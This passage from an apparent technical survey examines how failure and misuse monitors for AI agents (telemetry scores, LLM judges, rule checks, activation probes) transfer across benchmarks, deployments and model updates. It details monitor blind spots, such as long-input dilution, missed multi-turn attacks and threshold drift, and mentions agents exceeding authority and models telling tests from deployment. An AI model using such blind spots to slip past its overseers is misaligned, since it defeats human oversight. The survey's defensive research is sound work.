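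Dubey's tests on other people's data had nearly the opposite result. On AFTraj-2K, the monitor's ranking was still useful (AUROC 0.745), but it caught under 5% of failures at a 5% false-alarm limit. Dubey concludes that only the ranking transferred, not the threshold.

A badly placed threshold is only part of the explanation. AUROC covers the whole ranking, while a 5% budget uses only the top of it, and most failures in this collection ended too soon to reach the top. The monitor caught 51% of the failures that had at least nine steps after their start. Only 53 of the 771 failures lasted that long, but they account for about 27 of the roughly 37 detections. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the short failures but would also raise more false alarms.

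On ATBench, a collection of safe and unsafe runs, the AUROC was similar (0.779), but the monitor caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught 51% of those in which the agent exceeded its authority and 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information. A monitor's ranking of runs doesn't always carry over either. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that Dubey's monitor scored close to chance on the SWE-rebench coding runs.

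The best monitor for one set of runs was not reliably the best for another. Dubey also tested a simpler monitor that measures how unusual each change between steps is, without keeping a running sum. It beat the main monitor on one set of short research runs, with an AUROC of 0.848 against 0.777, but its AUROC on ATBench was 0.457.

### What other monitors' outside tests leave out

Three other monitors published in 2026 have impressive scores, but their tests say little about how many false alarms they would raise elsewhere.

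In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on runs labelled as successes or failures to predict failure from the steps an agent had taken so far. Their data covered four benchmarks and 39 language models. They used conformal calibration to set thresholds for a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The actual rate was between 7.2% and 9.1% on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and between 10.8% and 13.1% on tau2-bench.

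The actual rates were therefore close to the target. This is unsurprising because Huang and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each benchmark, and every test task also appeared in the training data. They write that performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) did test a monitor on outside data. The monitor compares an agent's steps with its task and checks whether their order resembles the valid sequences it learned from. Advani created failures by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into valid sequences, and the monitor caught 91% of these with 94% precision. On outside data, it caught 86% of 3,802 bad runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 from the Who&When collection of multi-agent failures.

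Neither outside collection contained healthy runs, so the monitor's false-alarm rate on them is unknown. Two LLM judges caught all 184 Who&When failures, but a monitor that flagged every run would have done the same. False alarms may also be more common on longer tasks. Advani found that precision fell on sequences of more than ten steps because the network reproduced long valid sequences poorly.

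The third monitor, from *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is a language model with 7 billion parameters. After every step, it checks whether the run has gone wrong and, if so, identifies the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues trained it on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs they built for that purpose. On held-out runs from the collection, it flagged 4 of 169 healthy runs and 129 of 163 failing ones (79%). The count of 129 is calculated from the published scores.

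On Who&When, AgentForesight named the decisive step with 57.7% accuracy, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages appear to count only the failures that each model flagged, since they match 15 of 26 and 16 of 42, while other models' results fit a denominator of 43. If those are the true counts, the dataset has at least 43 failures. AgentForesight then found about as many decisive steps as GPT-4.1 but flagged at most about 60% of the failures, well below its rate on its own collection. Because Who&When has no healthy runs, the test can't show whether AgentForesight's low false-alarm rate carried over.

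### Injected and organic failures

Most of the failures in Dubey's tests were injected, and the monitor's detection rate depended heavily on the type of failure. These are its detection rates across nine collections of runs by real agents, not all of which contain every type.

| Injected failure | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same actions | 48–100% |
| A cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
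| An abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Garbled tool results | 5–50% |
| A wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor was least effective when the content was wrong but the agent behaved normally. Dubey added features that compare a tool's result with the request, which raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. These features did not help when the corruption never reached the recorded text, so an operator whose logs omit tool results could not expect the same gain.

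To obtain organic failures, Dubey ran an agent 30 times at a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Of the eleven runs that failed, seven stopped without finishing or reporting an error, three contained invented counts, and one mixed retrieved facts with unsupported ones. With their original calibration, the behavioural monitors caught one of the three runs with invented counts, and their AUROC on the organic runs was between 0.31 and 0.42.

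These AUROCs are too imprecise to show that the monitors did worse than chance. With 11 failures and 19 other runs, random scoring would give an AUROC between about 0.28 and 0.72 in 95% of samples. But AUROCs below chance would make sense here, because a run that stops early has fewer steps in which its running sum can grow.

In a follow-up with 55 runs, Dubey recalibrated the monitor's baseline for healthy behaviour using runs at the same high temperature, but it still flagged 36% of healthy runs. Recalibration had worked for Llama, so these false alarms may be due to how varied the runs were or how few healthy ones were available. The follow-up could not measure how well the monitor detects invented figures, because the runs produced only two and Dubey's plan had called for at least ten.

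AgentForesight's results also suggest that injected failures are easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues injected errors into successful runs and used LLM judges to locate the decisive step in runs that had failed without injected errors. The proportion of each kind of failure varied by type of task. The scores below, out of 100, combine how often a monitor names the exact decisive step across all failing runs with how often it does so across the failing runs it flags.

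| Tasks | Share of failures injected | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100% | 78.9 | 49.3 |
| Mathematics | 84% | 77.4 | 50.3 |
| Research and other tool use | 31% | 48.7 | 41.8 |

AgentForesight led DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model prompted to do the same job, by 27 to 30 points where most failures were injected and by 7 points where most were organic. AgentForesight may have learned to recognise traces of the injection process, but the tasks also differ, and the decisive step of an organic failure is less certain because judges had to find it.

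### How accurate is the judge?

An operator might use a lightweight monitor to choose which steps an LLM judge should examine. Dubey tested this arrangement in a simulator that generates telemetry without running an agent, and assumed the judge would catch 90% of failures and raise false alarms 2% of the time. Under those assumptions, the arrangement kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would provide, with 8% of the judge calls.

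Dubey then measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts from labelled runs. It caught 55% of failures (95% interval 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms 5% of the time. When Dubey put these rates into the simulator, the arrangement still saved calls but kept only 43% of the detections. The arrangement had met its target in four of five simulations with the assumed judge, but met it in none with the measured one.

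The judge caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted context. The telemetry monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases in the same collection, so the two monitors could complement each other. A judge's overall detection rate also depends on the mix of failures. This judge would catch about 92% of failures if 90% were changes of goal and the rest were corrupted context, but 59% if the two types were equally common.

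Judges' performance also varied between benchmarks. Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to predict failure within three steps and measured its average precision. Random scoring would give an average precision roughly equal to the share of positive cases, which was about 9% on tau2-bench and similar on SkillsBench. The judge scored 0.396 on tau2-bench but only 0.080 on SkillsBench, no better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif's judge also did no better than chance on SILENT-Bench.

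The more often an operator consults a judge during a healthy run, the more likely the judge is to raise a false alarm. If a judge is wrong about 5% of healthy steps and its errors are independent, it will flag 46% of healthy runs that last 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues queried each model after every step and counted a false alarm if the model flagged a healthy run at any step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 43% of healthy runs and GPT-4.1 flagged 86%. A false-alarm rate measured on single prompts therefore cannot be used as the rate for whole runs.

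### Checks that don't depend on past runs

Dubey's deterministic checks transferred much better than the telemetry monitor. One check recomputes the agent's total, and the other, a coverage check, confirms that the agent made every call the task required. Dubey wrote both using the first set of runs below and then left them unchanged.

| Runs | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 96% | 0 of 63 |
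| 120 runs on new tasks | 93% | 0 of 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the same new tasks | 110 of 110 | 0 of 10 |

The Llama result is encouraging but limited. Llama failed 110 of its 120 runs, leaving only ten healthy ones. None of those ten caused a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%. The tasks were also the same as in the second row, so only the model was new.

The checks have an advantage because they test a fact about the task, while the telemetry monitor tests whether a run resembles earlier ones. Whether a total follows from the tool results doesn't depend on which model wrote it or how long it took. The checks also kept working at the higher temperature, where they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 38 healthy runs. The telemetry monitor caught 40% and flagged six of those healthy runs.

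A fixed rule does not necessarily carry over to a new deployment. Mohammadi's rule compared the order of tool calls in each run with a script, and it failed when a live agent worked in a different order.

A third check tests whether each tool result is in a format the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of injected context corruption, nearly always within one step. It also caught 44% of runs in which the agent repeated itself, but none of the other injected failures. An operator would have to update the check whenever a supplier changed a tool's output format, or it could start flagging healthy runs.

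Such checks cannot catch some failures. If a tool returns a wrong price in the right format, the agent's total will be consistent with that price, and only an outside source can reveal the error. The coverage check requires a list of necessary calls. A benchmark's author can write this list in advance, but it may not exist for an open-ended request. Recomputing totals also cannot show whether a summary is fair or a code change is well designed.

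A rule can also detect real policy violations that have little to do with whether the task succeeded. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for the shop in tau2-bench, such as requiring refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. The rules flagged 19 of 94 failed runs and 21 of 265 successful ones, so more than half of the flagged runs had succeeded. But the researchers confirmed each violation in the original record, and in five of the successful runs the shop's software never rejected the forbidden action. An operator who cares about the policy would want to know about those runs, even though the benchmark counts them as successes.

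## Do probes on a model's internal activations carry over better?

Monitors that rely on an agent's wording or timing can break when the agent starts to write differently. A probe instead uses the model's hidden states, which may depend less on the exact words. Naagarajan and Streif's results suggest this, since their activation monitor kept working when a new model played the customer and their text monitor did not. But hidden states are specific to one set of model weights, so an update can change the probe's input even if the agent behaves as before.

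Most of the evidence from deployed systems concerns probes that detect what a text is about, such as a cyberattack or a home address. Probes that predict whether an agent will fail have been tested much less outside the environments their training data came from.

### From hidden states to a score

Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state for every token. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a hidden state is a list of 8,192 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

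s_j = w · x_j + b,

where x_j is the hidden state at token j, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability.

To train the probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, saves the hidden states from one layer, and adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σ [y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)],

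where y is 1 for an example the probe should flag and 0 for any other. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The model's own weights stay fixed. Running the finished probe costs almost nothing, because the model computes its hidden states anyway.

A text with n tokens produces n hidden states, but the monitor must output a single score. Ruan and colleagues use only the hidden state of the last token in each action. Other probes combine the hidden states of all the tokens, and how they combine them matters a great deal for longer inputs.

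Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the alarm sounds when the overall score is above 0. An attention-weighted probe learns a second list of weights, q, and gives token j the share a_j = exp(q · x_j) / Σ exp(q · x_k) of the total. Suppose this makes each token in the request count 148 times as much as any token outside it.

| Method | Formula | Score with 20 other tokens | With 10,000 | With 900,000 |
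|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) · Σ s_j | 1.5 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Attention-weighted mean | Σ a_j · s_j | 3.97 | 0.14 | −0.98 |
| Maximum | max s_j | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest mean of any 10 neighbouring s_j | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean loses the request in 10,000 tokens of other text. Attention delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores 4, a harmless text of 40 tokens has a 0.4% chance of containing one, and a harmless text of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. A rolling mean is a compromise. A single such token raises the mean of its ten-token window only to −0.5, too low for an alarm.

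### Stopping doomed runs early

Ruan and colleagues trained their failure probes on runs by three small models in two environments, the crafting game TextCraft and the simulated shop WebShop. They used 800 runs per model in each environment. They fitted a separate probe for each of the first six rounds and tested the probes on tasks that weren't used for training.

After each of these rounds, the system stops the run if the probe's score exceeds that round's threshold. The researchers set each threshold using a statistical bound on how many successful runs would survive it. They then searched 46,656 combinations of limits for the one that saved the most tokens while letting a chosen share of successful runs finish. They call this share recall, so 90% recall means a false-alarm rate of 10%.

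They later repeated the exercise in ALFWorld, the simulated household, as a stress test.

| Environment | Model | Tokens saved at 10% false alarms | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |
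| ALFWorld | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 10.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% | 2.4% |

Several checks worked much better than one because the signal appeared at different times. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. In that test, the best single check saved 8.3% of tokens at the 10% setting, while the full system saved 54.9%.

On ALFWorld, the system stopped almost none of Qwen3-1.7B's runs because it had little to calibrate on. The model succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, which left few successful runs for setting the thresholds. Stopping so few runs protected the successful ones, but 78% of the runs failed, and most of the effort spent on those was wasted.

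None of these results shows a probe working in an environment it wasn't fitted on. Ruan and colleagues fitted new probes and thresholds each time, and they write that transfer without refitting remains untested. If the distribution shifts, they advise updating both with labelled data. The method carried over to ALFWorld, but an operator who adopts it has to collect runs from the new deployment and determine which succeeded.

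That cost can be substantial. Ruan and colleagues calculate that a probe pays for itself after

N = C / (s · c − m)

runs, where C is the cost of collecting the data and fitting the probe, c is the average cost of a run, s is the share saved, and m is the cost of monitoring one run. If monitoring is free and C is just the cost of the recorded runs, the best TextCraft probe pays for itself after about 1,330 runs at the 10% setting. The ALFWorld probe for Qwen3-1.7B needs about 11,000. An operator who has to refit the probe for every new set of tools pays C again each time.

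The hidden states contained information that simple behavioural features missed. At the 5% setting in WebShop, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B saved 41.6% of tokens, while a scorer that used message lengths, error words and the model's confidence in its own words saved 9.9%. Combining the two gave no further improvement.

Some of this information may be about how hard the task is, especially after one round, when the agent has hardly begun. Hidden-state probes performed close to chance when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same coding task.

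### Detecting a topic and predicting a failure

Good results from probes for misuse or personal data don't guarantee good results from failure probes. A probe for misuse or personal data detects something already in the text, while a failure probe has to predict an outcome that may depend on later events, such as a tool timing out or a customer's reply.

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, features from a Llama model identified the domain of a prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six tests, training a probe in one domain did not help in another.

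This suggests how a failure probe might go wrong in deployment. If most failures in its training data involve baggage claims, the probe can score well by recognising baggage claims. It would then raise false alarms on successful runs that involve baggage claims and miss failures in other runs.

Signals of success and failure carry over to some extent between reasoning tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested each task's probe on 24 other tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes scored above chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, but the average AUROC was only 0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen between tasks of the same type, and 0.65 and 0.62 between tasks of different types. Llama's arithmetic probes reached 0.55 to 0.60 on other types of task.

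A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 could help an operator decide which finished runs to review first, but that score is far too low for stopping runs automatically. SAFE's probe also did much worse on new tasks when it monitored a real robot arm.

### From synthetic text to outside data

Probes that classify a conversation by its content have done better on unfamiliar data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training texts in four languages and several tones. The researchers ran these texts through Llama-3.3-70B and fitted the probes to hidden states from layer 31 of 80.

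The probes were tested on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and tool-use dialogues. The best designs had a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same job. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

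The test data were also easier to classify than deployment traffic would be. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those rated 4 to 7 and those GPT-4o was unsure about. They then balanced the data so that half the conversations were high-stakes. With a detection rate of 43% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, precision would be 98% on such data but 30% in traffic where 1% of conversations are high-stakes. Borderline conversations would probably lower precision further.

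Four of the six collections were not completely new, because McKenzie and colleagues had used separate portions of them to compare probe designs. Of the two they had held back, the probes beat every language model except Llama-3.3-70B on a collection of harmful prompts, but did worse than nearly all of them on the mental-health posts. They could not explain the second result.

Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the target collection improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted model. Half of the added conversations were high-stakes. If 1% of an operator's traffic is high-stakes, finding 16 such conversations would mean reviewing about 1,600 chosen at random. The synthetic texts still helped when 256 target conversations were available, so an operator should keep the synthetic data when adding real examples.

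In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for spam and honesty detection with only one to ten positive examples. Training on many negatives usually worked better than balancing the classes. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. A reliable agent produces many healthy runs and few failures, so the same approach might suit failure probes, though the study did not test any.

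McKenzie and colleagues also found that probes depend partly on surface wording. Their probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". To try to prevent this, they had filtered out training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could recognise from a few telltale words.

### Text the monitored model did not write

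Llama processed McKenzie and colleagues' training texts but did not write them. Researchers call such data off-policy, and data that the monitored model generates itself on-policy. The distinction matters little for a probe on user messages, because the monitored model never writes those.

The source of the training runs matters more for a failure probe, which depends on the states an agent reaches while choosing its own actions. A developer whose agent seldom fails might train the probe on another agent's failed runs. The hidden states would then come from a model processing decisions it might never make, and the probe could learn to recognise the other agent's habits. Ruan and colleagues avoided this by replaying each agent's own runs through the same model. McKenzie and colleagues' results are encouraging for synthetic conversations, but they don't show that off-policy runs are good enough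 for training a probe to predict failure.

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses probes in production to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in customers' messages to an AI agent. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that privacy concerns ruled out training on real customer data, so the developers trained the probes on synthetic messages and then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese.

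The probes use a second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes the messages alongside the main model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared probes on Llama's raw hidden states with probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder probes kept much more of their detection rate on real messages than the raw probes did, and Rakuten deployed the autoencoder probes.

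This result did not require access to the model's internals. A smaller text classifier that the developers had fine-tuned on the same synthetic data found as many items with exactly the right boundaries, and more under a looser criterion. Goodfire notes that most earlier studies found no advantage for autoencoder features, so the ranking may depend on the task, the languages or the size of the shift.

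The probes did beat prompting. When Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find personal data itself, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 51%. A probe on the same model scored 96%. An LLM judge can therefore do poorly even when the model's hidden states contain the information.

### When inputs get longer

The choice of averaging method can badly affect a monitor, as Google's misuse probes show. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Nearly all the training prompts were short. For the long tests, the researchers surrounded requests with code from public repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

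The table shows the share of attacks each classifier missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged. Each probe used the threshold that did best on separate data, which contained no long prompts.

| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Flagged short harmless prompts | Flagged long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
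| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

These results match the worked example. On long prompts, the mean probe detected 0.9% of attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless requests, so its alarms were hardly better than random. Averaging had diluted the signal from the attacks with the surrounding code. The probe that used the maximum instead found the attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

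The researchers' preferred fix takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score. It reduced the share of long attacks missed to 3.0% without any long training prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better, but cost 22 times as much because the hidden states no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

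An overall score could have hidden the problem. The attention probe missed seven in eight long attacks, but its weighted error across all the tests was 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the repaired probe. In that weighting, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

Agent inputs are often long because every tool result adds to the text. A failure monitor that averages hidden states over a whole run could work well on ten-step benchmark tasks but miss an error in a run with hundreds of steps. An operator can test for this with little effort by padding recorded failures with harmless steps and seeing whether the monitor's score drops, although a padded run is still easier for the monitor than a real long one.

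The repair helped much less with attacks that developed over several messages. The preferred probe missed 26% of these, compared with 9% of short attacks, and the training data included only 41 multi-turn examples. An agent's run is more like such a conversation than like a short request surrounded by code. The problem may therefore be that meaning builds up over time, which a ten-token window is poorly suited to capture.

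The false alarm rate also depended on the type of prompt. The preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A company whose customers are mostly security engineers could therefore get far more false alarms than it would expect from the rate on ordinary prompts.

Goodfire handled long messages by splitting them into chunks of at most 128 tokens and running the model on each chunk separately. This works for detecting a phone number, which is visible within its chunk. It would work less well for a failure monitor, because the chunk where the agent says it issued a refund might not include the tool calls that contradict it.

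### Using a probe to decide when to call a judge

A probe takes little compute, so in a cascade it can screen every input and pass only some to an LLM judge. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Inputs that score below the lower one are treated as harmless, those above the upper one are treated as attacks, and the rest go to the judge. One cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower measured error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

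McKenzie and colleagues found that probes and judges make different mistakes. Averaging their scores worked better than using the probe alone, even when the judge was worse than the probe. Using a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge only on the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain also worked as well as using the judge alone on all of them.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the judge the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. This rule would not suit most deployments, and they say they would not recommend it for a real system. In a balanced test set, the median falls near the boundary between high and low stakes. But if only 1% of conversations are high-stakes, the median conversation is an ordinary one, and the judge would review cases that are almost certainly harmless.

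A cascade can also hide a probe's failure to transfer. In the worked example, the mean score for a harmful request in a long text was −0.99, almost the same as for text with no request at all. Such an input would fall below the lower threshold and never reach the judge. An operator can guard against this by sending the judge a small random sample of the inputs that score below this threshold. The system also depends on the judge's accuracy, as Dubey found when a real judge replaced the accurate one assumed in simulation.

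### When the monitored model changes

A probe trained on one model cannot run on another if the models' hidden states have different lengths. If the lengths match, as they usually do when a developer updates a model, the probe will run, but its scores may no longer mean the same thing.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related properties on two open models, then modified the models while leaving the probes unchanged. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1% to 3% of tests, depending on the method. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of tests, and about one test in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70.

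Probes for personal data had a large drop in AUROC in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that told unsafe requests from safe ones that sounded similar. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was usually still in the hidden state, but in a different direction.

Duan also repaired the old probes using only unlabelled prompts, by running them through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new hidden states to the old ones. The repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it, but the bar was fairly low, since a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

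A probe's AUROC can also stay nearly the same while its threshold stops giving the intended false-alarm rate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of probes that detect harmful prompts so that they flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to a different public version of each model. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in the 18 main tests, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in another.

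| Update | False-alarm rate multiplied by | Detection rate before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 74%, 70% | 0.979, 0.975 |

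In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor in the table is higher because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data. If 1% of prompts were harmful, precision would fall from 28% to 5%. An operator would notice that many alarms, but the failure in the second row is more dangerous because the probe missed far more harmful prompts while raising fewer alarms.

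It isn't clear why Duan found large losses in AUROC while Shire and Kim found almost none. Duan used the last token of each prompt and at most 1,000 examples per probe. Shire and Kim averaged over tokens and trained on 3,200 examples. The updates also differed.

Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that 1% of those prompts would trigger an alarm. In the nine tests of their first set of updates, this brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Mapping the new hidden states to the old ones, as Duan had done, preserved the ranking but was less reliable for the threshold. With one type of map, false-alarm rates were off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test.

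Resetting a failure probe after a model update would be harder. An operator can reuse harmless prompts with the new model, but a healthy run consists partly of the old model's decisions, and the new model might act differently. The operator would therefore need to collect new runs from the updated agent and establish which of them were healthy.

Other kinds of monitor can also depend on the agent's model. Dubey's telemetry monitor fell to chance when it moved from Qwen to Llama. A probe on a separate model, like the one at Rakuten, avoids this problem because the operator can leave that model unchanged when the agent's model is updated. But the probe has access only to the text that the agent receives and produces, so it would not capture any additional information in the agent's hidden states. It could also still be affected if the updated agent wrote differently.

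## How can the gap between test and deployment be measured?

Duan, like Shire and Kim, could measure how a model update affected a probe because labelled examples existed for both versions of the model. An operator preparing to deploy a failure monitor usually has labelled benchmark runs and, at best, unlabelled live runs. One family of measures compares the two sets of runs directly and doesn't require labels. A second family compares the conclusions drawn from each set, such as which of several monitors is best, and requires labels for both.

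### Telling test runs from live runs

The simplest way to compare benchmark runs with live runs is to train a classifier to tell them apart. The operator labels each benchmark run 0 and each live run 1, trains the classifier on some of the runs, and measures its error on the rest. If the classifier does no better than chance, it has found no difference between the two sets.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, turn this error into a distance. For a class H of classifiers, the distance between the test distribution S and the live distribution T is

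d_H = 2 · max |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]|,

where the maximum is over all classifiers h in H. If the two samples are equally large and the best classifier is wrong on a share e of the runs, then d_H = 2(1 − 2e). The distance is 0 when e is 50% and 2 when the classifier makes no mistakes.

Standard tests of language models are close to the maximum distance from deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.2 classified complete records by whether they were evaluations. It labeled at least 98.9% of records in every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. This detector's results alone imply a distance of at least 1.87. However, it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, and these cues may not affect a monitor at all.

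In another version, a judge sees one simulated and one real transcript and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the simulated transcript, so 50% means that the judge can't tell the two apart. A win rate of 10% means that the judge picks the real transcript in 90% of pairs, which is like an AUROC of 0.9.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model being audited. The audited models acted as judges. When the simulating model revised each of its actions using the audited model's criticism, the win rate rose from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1%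 to 6% for GPT-5.5.

Simulations of coding sessions can come much closer to real use. The OpenAI researchers who ran the GPT-5.2 test also used a language model to imitate the tools in OpenAI employees' coding sessions. A judge mistook the simulated ending of a session for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rate rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the codebase as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, though a different judge might still tell the endings apart.

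The comparison must control for differences in failure rate. If 40% of benchmark runs fail and 1% of live runs do, a classifier can tell many benchmark runs from live ones just by recognising failures. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) guards against a similar problem by including 10 sessions with misbehaviour among its 30 real ones. It also compares each simulated continuation with the real session it continues, because some real sessions look artificial too.

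Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance without training a classifier. It needs a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two runs, such as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where x and y are lists of features and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are random test runs, y and y′ are random live runs, and E is the average. If two test runs have an average similarity of 0.6, two live runs 0.5, and a test run and a live run 0.3, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5. With this kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

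To check whether a measured gap could be due to chance, the operator shuffles the "test" and "deployment" labels many times and recalculates the gap each time. The result depends on which features the operator chooses. For example, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) computed on message lengths will miss a change in the order of tool calls. An advantage of a classifier is that the operator can inspect which features it used.

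### What a distance says about a monitor

Ben-David and colleagues connect the distance to a classifier's error after a move. For a monitor h with error ε_S(h) on test runs, the error on live runs satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d_HΔH + λ.

The distance here is measured over a larger class, HΔH, which contains every set of runs on which two monitors in H disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single monitor in H could achieve. If λ is large, no monitor in H works well in both settings. The bound holds because the rate at which two monitors disagree can change by at most half the distance from one setting to the other, and because a monitor's error is at most its rate of disagreement with the monitor that achieves λ, plus the error of the monitor that achieves λ.

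The bound is rarely tight enough to give an operator a useful number. Suppose a monitor is wrong on 10% of test runs, λ is 5%, and the operator wants a guarantee of at most 30% error on live runs. Half the distance can then be no more than 0.15, so even the best classifier in HΔH would have to be wrong at least 42.5% of the time when telling test runs from live ones. Estimating the distance from m runs per setting also adds a term,

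4 · √((2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

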